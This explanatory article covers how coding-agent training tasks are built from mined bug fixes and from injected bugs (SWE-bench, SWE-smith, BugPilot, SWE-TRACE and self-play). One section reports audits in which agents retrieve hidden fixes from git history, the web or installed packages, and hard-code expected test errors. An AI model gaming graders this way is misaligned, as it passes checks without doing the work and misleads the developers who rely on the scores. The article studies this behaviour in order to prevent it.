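# Injected bugs and recently collected issues as alternatives to old fixes in coding-agent training

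## How a fixed bug becomes a training task, and how its answer leaks

A coding agent is a large language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. Given a program and a description of a fault, it investigates and produces a changed version of the code. Developers train agents on repair tasks that a machine can grade. Each task includes a program with a bug, a description of the symptom, and automatic tests that check whether the repair succeeded. Training takes thousands of these tasks, and the obvious source is the public record of bugs that open-source projects have already fixed. A task rebuilt from one of those bugs is called a *mined task*.

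Somebody has already published the fix for each mined task, so the agent can sometimes look it up instead of working it out, and the tests pass either way. Researchers have therefore tried other sources of tasks, each of which blocks some ways of looking up the answer but not others.

### Building one mined task

Most open-source projects keep their code in a *repository*, a folder of files with a record of its past versions. The usual software for this is Git, and the largest public host is GitHub. Each saved version is a *commit*. It holds a snapshot of all the files, a short message from its author and a pointer to the previous commit, so commits form a chain back to the project's beginning. A user who finds a bug opens an *issue*, a public note on the project's page. A developer with a fix submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that the maintainers review and merge into the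 main code if they accept it.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked out how to turn the record of a fixed bug into a graded task. In an invented example, a user of a calendar library reports that it crashes on 29 February, and three weeks later a developer merges a pull request that changes eight lines of the library and adds two tests for leap days. The task builder first checks that the pull request was merged, names the issue it resolves, and changes test files. The code as it stood just before the change becomes the *base commit*, where the crash still happens and the agent will start. The issue's title and body become the *issue text*. The builder adds only comments written before the developer's first commit, because later ones could reveal the fix.

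Then the builder splits the pull request in two. The changes to test files go to the grader. The remaining eight lines are the *upstream fix*, which the builder stores as the *reference solution*, a wider term for any stored code that solves a task. The builder runs the tests before and after applying the fix. The leap-day tests fail the first time and pass the second, which makes them *fail-to-pass tests*. Older tests that pass both times are *pass-to-pass tests*, and they guard against a repair that breaks something else. The builder discards any candidate that has no fail-to-pass test or will not install. Jimenez and colleagues also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that first appears in the fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue.

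This procedure reduced about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects to 2,294 tasks. On average, the agent gets 195 words of issue text and a codebase of 438,000 lines, and the upstream fix changes about 33 of those lines.

To run old tests, the builder has to recreate the software environment of the time, with the right versions of Python and of every library the project needs. Builders normally preserve this setup in a *container*, an isolated environment that holds the code and everything it depends on and starts in the same state on any machine. A container starts from a stored file called its *image*. The agent works inside the container but can't see the grading tests, which are therefore called *hidden tests*. They run after the agent stops, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. An agent's *resolve rate* is the share of tasks on which it earns a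 1. A *false pass* is a wrong solution that passes the tests, and a *false fail* is a correct solution that fails them.

SWE-bench was built for evaluation. Another 19,000 tasks were released with it for training, but without environments to run them in. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks with working environments that serves as the baseline for mined training tasks. The team extracted 64,689 candidates from 358 Python repositories, but narrowed the set to 11 repositories because they had to configure the dependencies largely by hand. Even then, producing 2,438 working tasks took around 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and the environment images take up 6 terabytes. Nearly a third of the tasks come from a single project, the data-analysis library pandas.

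### From a passed test to a trained model

The simpler way to use these tasks is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. An agent attempts many tasks, the trainer discards the recorded attempts that failed the tests, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Pan and colleagues collected 491 passing attempts by two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on them. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. But not every passing attempt was good training data. When the team added 868 passing attempts by the fine-tuned model itself, the resolve rate on another subset, SWE-bench Lite, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

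In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from its own attempts throughout training. It tries the same task several times, and training makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely. This has become the usual choice. In the updated version of their 2025 survey, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu report that 24 of 39 representative models released between February 2025 and May 2026 use it.

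In their basic form, both methods score an attempt only by its test result. Copying the eight lines therefore gets the same score of 1 as working them out.

### Five places to find the answer

The first is the model's memory. Language models learn from public text and code up to a date called the *training cutoff*, and a bug fixed before then may well be in that data. A task is *contaminated* if it or its answer appears in the training data. To test for this, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two Claude models only the issue text, without code or file names, and asked which files the fix had changed. The models named every changed file for 63% to 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 8% to 19% of tasks in SWE-rebench, a collection of more recent issues.

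Some of that gap could arise because a fix that touches many files is harder to list in full, and because the layout of a very famous project is easier to guess. When the researchers asked for only one correct file, the gap narrowed to 71–73% against 30–39%. That is still a large difference between two sets of popular Python projects, and recall of the tasks themselves is the most likely explanation. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, citing contamination in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

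The remaining places are *runtime leaks*, where the agent can find the reference solution while it is working. Local version history is the best known. Jimenez and colleagues made complete copies of each repository, with all commits, branches and tags, so that nobody could break a task by altering the original. But a complete copy also includes commits made after the task's starting point. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that Git does not delete later commits when a user switches the files back to an older one. Deleting the names that point to those commits is not enough, because the data stays on disk until Git's clean-up routine removes it. In the calendar example, the leap-day fix would be a few commits ahead of the agent's starting point, under a message that mentions leap days.

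This went largely unnoticed for nearly two years. In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, reported "multiple loopholes" in SWE-bench Verified, in a post covered by The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025). Agents had been searching the commit history inside the containers and finding the later fix. Members of the SWE-bench team replied that only recent models did this, in a small fraction of runs, although nobody had yet checked the existing runs systematically. The team removed the later commits from the images.

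An agent with network access can find the answer in more places. The merged pull request is on GitHub, and so is the current, repaired version of every file the agent has to fix. Copies of the benchmark are online too. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a run in which the agent came across a web page that displayed both the hidden tests and the reference solution.

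Leftover files and installed copies are easier to overlook. A container may hold a newer release of the program under repair, because another tool needed it or because the builder made the image years after the bug. Jain's example is a 2019 issue in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, failed because that copy already contained the fix, and concluded that a repair must exist somewhere. The agent learned only that much from the copy, but an installed Python library would usually include the fix as readable source code.

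Finally, the answer can leak through feedback from the grader. An agent that can submit repeatedly, or read the error messages from the hidden tests, can work out what the tests expect and write code that returns just that. The SWE-bench format prevents this within one attempt by grading only at the end, but an environment builder can undo that protection by letting the agent call the grader. Jain reports that an agent with similar knowledge, obtained from the hidden test files themselves, hard-coded the exact error message the tests checked for.

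### How much agents use the leaks

Jain's account comes from an audit that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, carried out in 2026 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. Cursor gave a second model the issue text and the full record of each of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, but not whether the run had passed. The second model judged that the agent had retrieved a known answer in 63% of the successful runs. Across all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web in 57%, and recovered the fix from the local history in 9%.

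Cursor then reran the benchmark after replacing the repository's history with a single commit and blocking network access except to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

If 63% of the successes were retrievals, they made up about 55% of all tasks. The score fell by only 14 points under the strict setup, about a quarter of that share, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of the bugs it looked up. Neither figure is exact, because Jain reports no human check on the auditor's labels, and the strict setup also removed resources engineers legitimately use, such as the project's earlier history and online documentation. Some of the lost points may therefore have nothing to do with leaks.

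*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, a study by Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division first published in June 2026, more cleanly isolates leakage through later commits. The researchers kept the internet off throughout and compared the public SWE-bench Pro containers with copies from which they had removed only the commits made after the base commit. Without those commits, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. GPT-5.4 lost 3.32 points and Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66, while most of the other commercial models barely changed. The open model Qwen3-Coder Next lost more than 14 points.

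Cursor had also tested Opus 4.6 and found a gap of under 1 point. This seems odd, since Cursor blocked more of the ways a model could find the leaked answer and should have seen the larger drop in score.

| | Jain (Cursor) | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network in the ordinary condition | open | closed |
| Network in the strict condition | closed except package registries | closed |
| History in the strict condition | all of it removed | only later commits removed |
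| Attempts per task | not stated | five |
| Loss for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro | under 1 point | 6.87 points |

Chance explains at most part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues ran five attempts per task and reported a margin of 1.6 points either way on each score. A single pass over 731 tasks would have a margin of about 3.6 points by the same calculation, which could make a seven-point gap less clear but would seldom hide it. The instructions to the agent probably matter more. Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. When Gupta and colleagues told four Qwen models to consult the history before editing anything, one of them, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 17 points higher than it did with the later commits removed. Internet access may also play a role, though none of these explanations is settled. An agent that can read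 documentation online may have less reason to search old commits, and in Cursor's strict condition it could still, in principle, download a newer release of the package it was repairing.

A third measurement supports the Amazon team's finding. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve found Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used the bundled history in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. Jain's conclusion that older models hardly exploit these leaks therefore looks too strong, at least for Opus 4.6. The conclusion that the web is the bigger leak for newer models is better supported. Gupta and colleagues measured Opus 4.8 at 68.5% with the network closed but the later commits still in place, which is much nearer to Cursor's strict score than to its open one.

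### Why a leak does more harm in training

A leak during training changes the model, while a leak during a test only makes the score unreliable. Testers can correct the score by sealing the container and running the test again, as Cursor did.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the trainer runs a group of attempts at one task and weights each by its reward minus the group's average. Suppose that, of eight attempts at a hard bug, seven try to reason out a fix and fail, while one finds the upstream fix in the repository history and passes. The average reward is 1/8, so the attempt that searched gets a weight of +7/8 and each honest attempt gets −1/8. Training then makes searching more likely and honest work on that bug slightly less likely. This happens mainly on hard tasks, because on easy ones the honest attempts pass too and searching gives no advantage. Searching also carries over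 between tasks better than any particular repair, since the same search works on every bug but each repair needs its own reasoning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a similar flaw, since the filter keeps the copied solutions and the model is trained to imitate them.

There is less direct evidence that this mechanism has shaped current models. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel and two other large projects, in an environment that prevented leaks by blocking the network and erasing all later commits. Eight of the models still searched for the fix, mostly on the harder tasks, and some moved on from the commit history to Git's raw storage and then to the rest of the disk. Gui believes they learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers, but did not test this by training a model with and without leaks, and sensible programmers also look for existing fixes at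 work. The ninth model, Opus 4.8, almost never searched for the fix. Gui takes this as a sign that Anthropic has fixed the problem, but Cursor's audit of the same model with web access suggests otherwise.

Trainers can seal their containers, as many now do, and they can also change where the tasks come from. *SWE-smith* (2025) puts a new fault, an *injected bug*, into working code. There is then no upstream fix to find, although the original code is itself an answer. *R2E-Gym* (2025) builds tasks from a project's ordinary commits, so an upstream fix still exists, but a machine can write the issue texts and tests. The SWE-rebench project keeps collecting recent issues, so that a trainer or tester can pick *fresh tasks*, whose issue and fix both appeared after a given model's training cutoff. The fix is still public by the time the agent starts work.

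## How SWE-smith puts bugs into working code

Most of the labour in building SWE-bench went into getting old code to run. Yang (2025), in *Introducing SWE-smith*, recalls that collecting the pull requests took one week and setting up the environments took another ten weeks of trial and error. Every mined task starts from a different commit. Someone building a task from 2021 might find that the newest release of a library no longer works with the old code, look up the release from that year, discover that a system file is missing, and then learn that the right version of another package no longer exists. Yang says that setting up the environment for a single task takes 45 minutes when things go well.

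Yang, who maintains the SWE-bench leaderboard, noticed that a project's dependencies keep changing but its code tends to stay. A function that somebody repaired in 2021 is usually still in the project in 2025, with the repair. A task builder can therefore undo the repair in the latest version, which installs without much trouble, and this is easier than going back to the 2021 version. Once the environment works, the builder can use any change that breaks the program, including bugs that nobody has ever fixed. SWE-smith therefore sets up the environment before creating tasks, whereas SWE-bench finds a task first and then tries to build an environment for it.

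### One environment per project

Yang's team started from the 5,000 most downloaded packages in the Python Package Index, the public catalogue of Python software. They dropped any with fewer than 1,000 stars on GitHub, along with the 12 projects in SWE-bench, which they needed for testing. For each remaining project they gave the latest commit to SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and told it to install the project and get the tests to pass. A typical run took 17 steps and cost 72 cents.

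One of the researchers then read the agent's log, worked out which steps mattered, and built a container image if more than 80% of the project's tests passed. This took about seven minutes per project. The researcher gave up on 17 projects and finished 128. The whole dataset took about 20 hours of human work, a tenth of what SWE-Gym needed.

SWE-bench needs a separate image for each task because each task has its own commit (see SWE-bench's *Overview*). In SWE-smith, all tasks from one project share an image. Its 50,137 tasks take up 295 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the space SWE-Gym needs for far fewer tasks. Individual images are about the same size in both (2.3 gigabytes in SWE-smith and 2.6 in SWE-Gym), so the difference comes almost entirely from sharing. *SWE-smith* estimates that 50,000 tasks built the SWE-bench way would need 50 to 150 terabytes.

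Sharing one snapshot across tasks somewhat reduces variety. Pandas alone supplied 2,277 of the tasks, and all of them use the same snapshot of pandas with a different bug in each. A mined collection includes many versions of a project, including designs that its maintainers later abandoned.

### Five ways to make a bug

Suppose the calendar library from the earlier example contains this function:

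```python
def days_in_february(year):
    """Return the number of days in February of the given year."""
    if is_leap(year):
        days = 29
    else:
        days = 28
    return days
```

The cheapest way to damage it needs no language model. A script turns the function into an *abstract syntax tree*, a representation in which every construct of the language is a node and its parts hang below it. The `if` statement here is a node with three parts: the condition, the block to run when the condition holds, and the block to run otherwise. A rule then changes the tree in some fixed way. One rule exchanges the two blocks, and after the script has converted the tree back into text, the middle of the function reads:

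```python
    if is_leap(year):
        days = 28
    else:
        days = 29
```

The tree lets the rule find every conditional reliably, however the programmer laid out the text. The 2025 paper uses 13 of these rules.

| Rule | Candidates that broke a test | Resulting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the lines of a function | 44% | 4,015 |
| Remove assignments | 49% | 2,661 |
| Swap the `if` and `else` blocks | 49% | 2,321 |
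| Remove conditionals | 44% | 2,311 |
| Remove methods from a class, and references to them | 47% | 1,180 |
| Remove loops | 44% | 860 |
| Swap operands (`a - b` becomes `b - a`) | 23% | 483 |
| Remove the parent of a class | 33% | 463 |
| Change an operator (`+` becomes `-`) | 30% | 450 |
| Remove `try` or `with` wrappers | 42% | 368 |
| Raise or lower a constant by 1 | 36% | 257 |
| Shorten an expression (`a + b + c` becomes `a + b`) | 30% | 225 |
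| Shuffle the order of methods in a class | 2% | 47 |

Before applying a rule, the script checks that the function or class contains what the rule needs. Most rules also skip very simple code, which the script recognises by counting conditionals, loops, comparisons and similar constructs. A rule changes each suitable place with a set probability, so a function with six conditionals may lose only some of them. Shuffling a class's methods almost never creates a bug, because Python looks methods up by name and their order rarely matters.

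The four most productive rules made 72% of the rule-based tasks, and they are fairly blunt. Slips a programmer might make, such as a wrong operator or a constant that is off by one, are much rarer. The four rules that alter expressions together account for 9%.

A language model can also write the bugs. In a method called LM Modify, the model receives a working function and a request to add a subtle logical bug that will break existing tests. For the February function, it might pass `year - 1` to `is_leap`. The team mostly used OpenAI's o3-mini. To vary the bugs, each request includes three suggestions picked at random from a list of nine, such as shifting a loop boundary by one, flipping a sign, or silently suppressing an error. The instructions also forbid comments that mark the bug, because the models tended to add them otherwise. Despite the random suggestions, the large majority of the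 bugs in the samples the researchers looked through were simple mix-ups of assignments, in which two variables receive each other's values.

In LM Rewrite, a script deletes the body of a function and asks a model to write it again, without asking for a bug. The model sees the rest of the file, the function's *signature* (its name and arguments) and its *docstring* (the short description under the signature), but not the original code. The pipeline discards the rewrites that break no test, which are about two-thirds of the total. Most of the rest contain unintended mistakes. For example, a rewrite might treat every year divisible by four as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. But docstrings leave many details unspecified, so the pipeline could also keep a sensible rewrite as a bug if it breaks a test by, say, raising a different type of error for a negative year.

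These methods usually change one function or class. To make larger tasks, a script combines bugs that have each already broken a test. It applies two to five of them to the same file, or to several files in the same subfolder. The script keeps to one subfolder because 75% of the SWE-bench tasks that change several files stay within one part of the project. A combined task is harder than a task with only one of its bugs, because the agent must find every bug to pass all the tests and earn the reward.

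### Undoing old repairs

The remaining method, PR Mirror, is the one Yang thought of first. The team began by using Git to reverse the changes from old pull requests, but this failed for the large majority. They examined 100 pull requests from sqlfluff, a tool that checks database queries, and found that most of the changes were still in the current code. Git could no longer find the right place to reverse them because the code around them had moved.

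A language model handles this better. It receives the old change and the current version of each affected file, then rewrites the file to undo the change. In the calendar example, it would reintroduce the 29 February crash into the current library. SWE-smith mostly used pull requests from 2023 onwards and skipped any that touched more than eight files, because no agent had solved a SWE-bench task that required editing more than six.

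Unlike SWE-bench, PR Mirror can use pull requests that have no linked issue or that don't change any test files. A model can write the missing issue text, and the project's current tests show whether undoing the change broke anything.

To test how faithful the reversals are, the researchers took 100 random SWE-bench tasks from the web framework Django and tried to recreate them in a current version of the code. They recovered 92. Of these, 84 broke exactly the same tests as the original tasks, and 8 broke only some of them, because Django's developers had since removed the other tests. This is good evidence for Yang's premise that old fixes survive in new code. The success rate doesn't apply to pull requests in general, because these 100 had already passed SWE-bench's filters. The researchers therefore knew that each one fixed something a test could detect. Of the pull requests the team collected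 for SWE-smith itself, about a third produced a task.

### Which bugs survive the tests

For every candidate bug, the pipeline runs the project's tests on the original code, records which ones pass, then applies the bug and runs them again. It keeps the bug only if at least one test that passed before now fails. The team also discarded bugs that made the tests run for longer than two minutes. According to SWE-smith's guide, *Validation & Evaluation*, at least one test must also keep passing.

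Suppose the calendar library has a test that expects 28 days for February 2023. With the two blocks swapped, the function returns 29, so this test fails and becomes the fail-to-pass test. A test of weekday names still passes, so it becomes a pass-to-pass test. If the library had no test for February, the pipeline would have dropped the candidate, even though the function would still return the wrong number of days.

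| Kind of bug | Tasks | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Cost per usable task | Median lines changed | Median failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined bugs | 10,092 | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 11 | 15 |
| Model-made modification | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ | 3 | 4 |
| Rule-based change | 15,641 | 40.2% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Blind rewrite | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 11¢ | 24 | 4 |
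| Reversed pull request | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 16¢ | 14 | 3 |

The cost per usable task is the cost per candidate divided by the share of candidates that survived, and the zero for combined bugs excludes any cost of producing the individual bugs. The other figures come from *SWE-smith*, which reports some of them inconsistently. One passage gives a yield of 13% for reversed pull requests, but the paper's counts, 2,344 out of 6,934, give 34%. A second breakdown also has higher medians for lines changed, for instance 19 for combined bugs and 20 for reversed pull requests, and *SWE-smith* does not explain the difference.

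Reversals are expensive because the model has to write out whole files, while a modification covers only one function. Even 16 cents is tiny compared with what an hour of an engineer's time costs. Yet the cheap kinds, modifications and rule-based changes, make up two-thirds of the collection. Reversed pull requests, the only kind that recreates a fault somebody actually had, make up less than 5%. This is partly because a project has thousands of functions to break but a limited number of suitable pull requests.

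The yield also depends on the project. In 27 of the 128 projects, more than three-quarters of the candidates broke a test, while in 10 projects fewer than a quarter did. Projects whose tests cover less of the code generally had lower yields.

The researchers compared the old and new procedures on Flask, another web framework. SWE-bench had produced 11 tasks from Flask's 2,434 pull requests, which took an estimated 38 hours of human work. With SWE-smith, setting up the environment took 10 minutes. The model then wrote 402 modified functions in 23 minutes for $2.47, and 267 of them passed validation, which took 14 minutes.

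Together, these 267 bugs also broke 422 of Flask's 474 tests at least once, whereas the 11 SWE-bench tasks broke 15 of 207. According to the researchers, this is because developers write most tests alongside code that already works, and maintainers reject changes that make those tests fail, so for most tests, the public record contains few bugs they could catch. An injected bug can therefore give an agent practice in parts of a program that no mined task touches. However, 267 bugs would break more tests than 11 under almost any method, and this run used only model-made modifications, which turned out to be very repetitive.

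### From a broken test to a finished task

A language model writes the issue text. It receives the change that made the bug, the code of one failing test chosen at random, the output of the failed tests, and a real issue from SWE-bench Verified as a sample of style. The instructions tell it to imitate the sample closely, down to bad formatting and irrelevant chatter. It should include code that reproduces the problem where possible, but it may not explain the cause or name the failing test. For the February bug it might write:

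> **February 2023 has 29 days??**
>
> I'm using this for a payroll calendar and everything after February came out a day late. `days_in_february(2023)` gives me 29, but it should be 28. Weirdly, 2024 gives 28.

The team also tried using fixed templates, the raw code and output of a failing test, and the original human-written issue as the issue text. Only 30% of the reversed pull requests have an original issue, and none of the other bugs do. The wording of the issue text affects how agents approach a task, and the pipeline doesn't check whether the text is too vague or gives away the solution.

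According to *SWE-smith*, the dataset cost $1,360 to make, of which $1,000 went to the bugs, $160 to the installation runs and $200 to the issue texts. The issue texts cost about 2.5 cents each and cover only about 10,000 bugs. Describing the other 40,000 at the same rate would add roughly $1,000.

The pipeline stores the bug as a *patch*, a text file that lists the lines to remove with a minus sign and the lines to add with a plus sign:

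```diff
     if is_leap(year):
-        days = 29
+        days = 28
     else:
-        days = 28
+        days = 29
     return days
```

SWE-smith applies this patch to a copy of the project's repository and saves the result as a *branch*, a named line of development in Git. Each task has its own branch, and the agent starts from the latest commit on it, called the base commit. The reference solution is the same patch applied in reverse, so it isn't stored in a separate file. Reversing the patch removes the lines marked with a plus sign and puts back those marked with a minus sign, which restores the original function. The agent's fix can differ from the original code. For example, the tests also pass if the agent replaces all four lines with `days = 29 if is_leap(year) else 28`.

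The stored record looks much like one from SWE-bench, so that existing tools can read it, but some of the fields hold different things.

| Field | In SWE-bench | In SWE-smith, for the February bug |
|---|---|---|
| `base_commit` | the project just before the fix | the branch with the two blocks swapped |
| `patch` | the upstream fix | the change that causes the bug |
| `problem_statement` | the issue that a user wrote | the complaint that the model wrote |
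| `FAIL_TO_PASS` | tests that the fix repairs | the test for February 2023 |
| `PASS_TO_PASS` | tests that pass before and after the fix | the tests that the bug leaves intact |
| `test_patch` | the test changes from the pull request | no such field |

The `patch` field is a trap for anyone used to SWE-bench, since it has the same name in both and the opposite effect.

The missing `test_patch` matters more. A SWE-bench builder can hide the failing tests because they arrived with the fix. In SWE-smith, the failing tests were already in the project, and the method described in the 2025 paper leaves them there, so an agent can run the test suite as its first action and see the February test fail. This is one reason the researchers call the tasks unsuitable for evaluation, although they note that deleting the failing tests from the agent's copy would be a simple remedy. A March 2026 copy of the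 validation guide still describes no such step.

### What answer is left to find

A reversed pull request is both an injected bug and a mined task. Its upstream fix is still on GitHub, along with any discussion of the problem, and an agent that found the fix would only need to adapt it to the newer code.

Nobody reported or repaired the other bugs, so there is no pull request to look up. This includes the combined bugs, which SWE-smith makes only from model-made and rule-based ones. But anyone can still read the original code in the project's public repository or in an installed release of the package. It is also one commit back in the history of the task's own branch, unless whoever builds the container removes that history.

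### Changes since the first release

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *SWE-smith* describes the same collection of about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. The dataset has since grown to 52,000 tasks, according to the package page that Yang maintains. SWE-smith's instructions for making bugs, *Create Instances*, closely follow the paper's methods. However, they require each pull request chosen for reversal to have at least one linked issue, a condition the paper had dropped. This should make original issue texts available more often but leave fewer candidates.

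The larger change is a move beyond Python. In January 2026 the team released 6,099 JavaScript bugs, made with 14 syntax-tree rules. These were 17% of the 35,697 candidates (SWE-bench, 2026), less than half the yield of the Python rules. The rules are probably not the main reason for the low yield, since 40 of the 74 projects produced no usable bugs. In 20 of those, the pipeline could not read the test results properly, and the team judged the other 20 not worth validating because they had too few candidates. The mathematics library mathjs, which has plenty of arithmetic and thorough tests, had a yield of 63%.

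Even with the environment built first, SWE-smith still depends heavily on a project's tests running and reporting results correctly. The team is working on checks to catch failures in either step before it generates any bugs. It has also begun to add JavaScript tasks that a separate tool, SWE-gen, creates by reversing pull requests, because rules that change a single function cannot always imitate repairs that span several files.

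## Other ways to break or remove working code

Most SWE-smith bugs are small, deliberate changes to a single function. Programmers often break code while adding something new, and *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) tries to produce bugs of that kind. Later projects have put bugs in well-tested code or trained a model specifically to inject them, and some remove working code and ask the agent to write it again.

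### Breaking code by accident

BugPilot's FeatAdd method starts with SWE-smith's 128 projects and their container images. In each one, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 looks through the project, chooses a feature to add and writes it. Its instructions are to avoid breaking anything that already works and to include related edits in at least two files. The pipeline then runs the project's tests. If any fail, the whole change becomes the bug, and a model writes the issue text from the test output.

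In the calendar library, the agent might add support for the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year. It gives `is_leap` an extra argument for the type of calendar but makes Julian the default, so existing code now treats 1900 as a leap year. A test of dates in 1900 fails, although it was not written to test the Julian calendar.

FeatAdd changes touch 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 in a sample of 1,000 SWE-smith tasks, and they add a net 416 lines. The fault is probably much smaller, since about half of those files are new and about half of the lines are documentation. The reference solution is the project as it was before the feature. The project's own tests also predate the feature, so an agent can also pass by deleting it.

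Some of the published examples may not be real bugs, because the filter keeps any change that makes a test fail, whether or not the program got worse. Faker, a library that generates fake data, has a test that compares its list of data categories with a fixed list. The agent added a category for technology terms, the test failed, and the issue text reports an unexpected entry. In an example from Pygments, a code-colouring library, the failing test's message congratulates the developer on improving a colour contrast and explains how to update the stored values. A human developer would have updated the test in both cases.

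It is also unclear whether all of these bugs are accidental. *BugPilot* mainly describes having the agent try several times per project and keeping the runs that broke something. But according to the caption of its pipeline diagram, if no test fails, the model has to keep changing the code until one does, which means it is no longer just adding a feature.

For comparison, Sonwane and colleagues told the same agent to plant bugs on purpose that would be impossible to find without a debugger. Most of the bugs involved stale stored values or data that two parts of the program shared by mistake. The researchers attribute this narrow range to planting bugs deliberately, but nearly all the suggestions in their instructions were about shared or changing data, so the wording probably contributed.

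FeatAdd uses many *tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) because it depends on the agent making mistakes. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 2.29 million tokens per task, over 100 times as many as their own method used. Sonwane and colleagues expect FeatAdd to become less effective as models improve and break less code. They suggest letting the weaker model that is being trained write the features instead.

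### Learning from old fixes

SWE-smith's PR Mirror puts an old bug back into the project it came from. SWE-at-Scale uses old fixes to train a model that can put similar bugs into other code. A 2022 forerunner, FixReverter, applied patterns from past fixes at new places in a program, according to *WitnessGym* (2026).

Chen and colleagues started with more than 134,000 fixes from four existing collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. For each fix, they computed the change that would turn the repaired file back into the buggy one. They dropped changes that mostly affected comments, imports or formatting, and checked that each remaining change worked in both directions. After balancing the bug types and inspecting the selection by hand, they had 13,407 examples from 688 repositories.

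They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on these examples. The model receives a complete, correct file and must produce the patch that breaks it, so it learns where to put a bug as well as what to change. After training on the leap-day fix in reverse, for instance, it might remove the leap-day handling from a payroll program that has never had this bug.

In a variant called SWE-at-Scale+, the fine-tuned model describes the bug in words, including its location, the edit and the visible effect, and a second model edits the code. The second model's instructions leave out the fact that the edit will cause a bug, to keep that model's own biases about bugs from influencing the result.

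Both variants keep a bug only if it makes a previously passing test fail, and a model then writes the issue text. In the main experiment, each variant had up to five attempts at each file, and people also rejected trivial damage such as an empty function. The basic variant produced a usable task for 72.6% of the targets and SWE-at-Scale+ for 94.0%. SWE-smith's yields are lower, but they count each candidate separately. The files in this experiment also came from SWE-bench Verified tasks, so somebody had already fixed a tested bug in each, and their test coverage is probably better than average.

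Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model repeats itself by having it generate 200 candidates for each of 50 files. About 47% were usable, and 88% of the usable patches were distinct, compared with 62% for SWE-smith's LM Modify method running on a larger model. Distinct patches can still contain the same mistake, so the researchers also used entropy to measure the spread of bug types within each file. It was 2.06 bits for SWE-at-Scale, equivalent to about four equally common types per file, and 1.22 bits for LM Modify, equivalent to a little over two.

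### Aiming at code that tests reach

SWE-smith discards many candidates because no test notices them. One remedy is to look at the tests before choosing what to break.

*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to rewrite functions and classes without seeing the original code, as in SWE-smith's LM Rewrite. For about two-fifths of the final bugs, the chance of choosing a function or class was proportional to the number of tests that run it. For the rest, targets were chosen at random without this weighting. Of 21,804 rewritten versions of seven projects, 9,459 (43%) failed at least one test.

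Pham and colleagues also note that the original code can be a poor reference solution. A rewrite can differ from the original in many harmless ways, so restoring the original can change far more than the bug requires. For training examples, they preferred repairs that an agent found on its own, and collected 3,018 of these for 1,661 of the bugs.

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) break only functions that tests reach. They began with more than 1,000 repositories and kept the 77 that they could build in a container and whose tests would run. For each project, they ran the tests and recorded which functions each test reached. They give the model that writes the bug the target function and the relevant tests, which show what behaviour to break.

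The researchers compared this with ordinary injection on 25 projects:

| | Candidates | Kept after filtering | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tests | 59,002 | 20,638 | 35.0% |
| With the tests | 49,318 | 24,995 | 50.7% |

The comparison changes both the choice of function and what the model sees, so it doesn't show which helped more. Nearly half of the candidates still failed. One likely reason is that a test can run a function without checking its result. For example, a test that prints the calendar page for February runs `days_in_february`, but it may check only the heading.

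SWE-TRACE's filter checks for more than a broken test, so it also rejected some candidates for other reasons. The failure must be repeatable, the issue text must match it without giving away the repair, and the task must not be too easy. The filter kept about 60,000 of 140,000 candidates across all 77 projects.

### A model that sets its own tasks

All these methods finish making the bugs before training starts. In *self-play*, a model produces new tasks during training and then tries to solve them. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train a single model in two roles, the *injector* and the *solver*. They give the injector a container with a project and its dependencies, but no issue texts and no instructions for running the tests. It has to work out how to test the project and then submit five files, which together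 make up the *bug artifact*:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Test script | commands that run a chosen set of tests |
| List of test files | the tests that the grader restores before each grading run |
| Test parser | a program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures |
| Bug patch | the change that breaks the code |
| Test-weakening patch | a change that deletes or loosens tests that would catch the bug |

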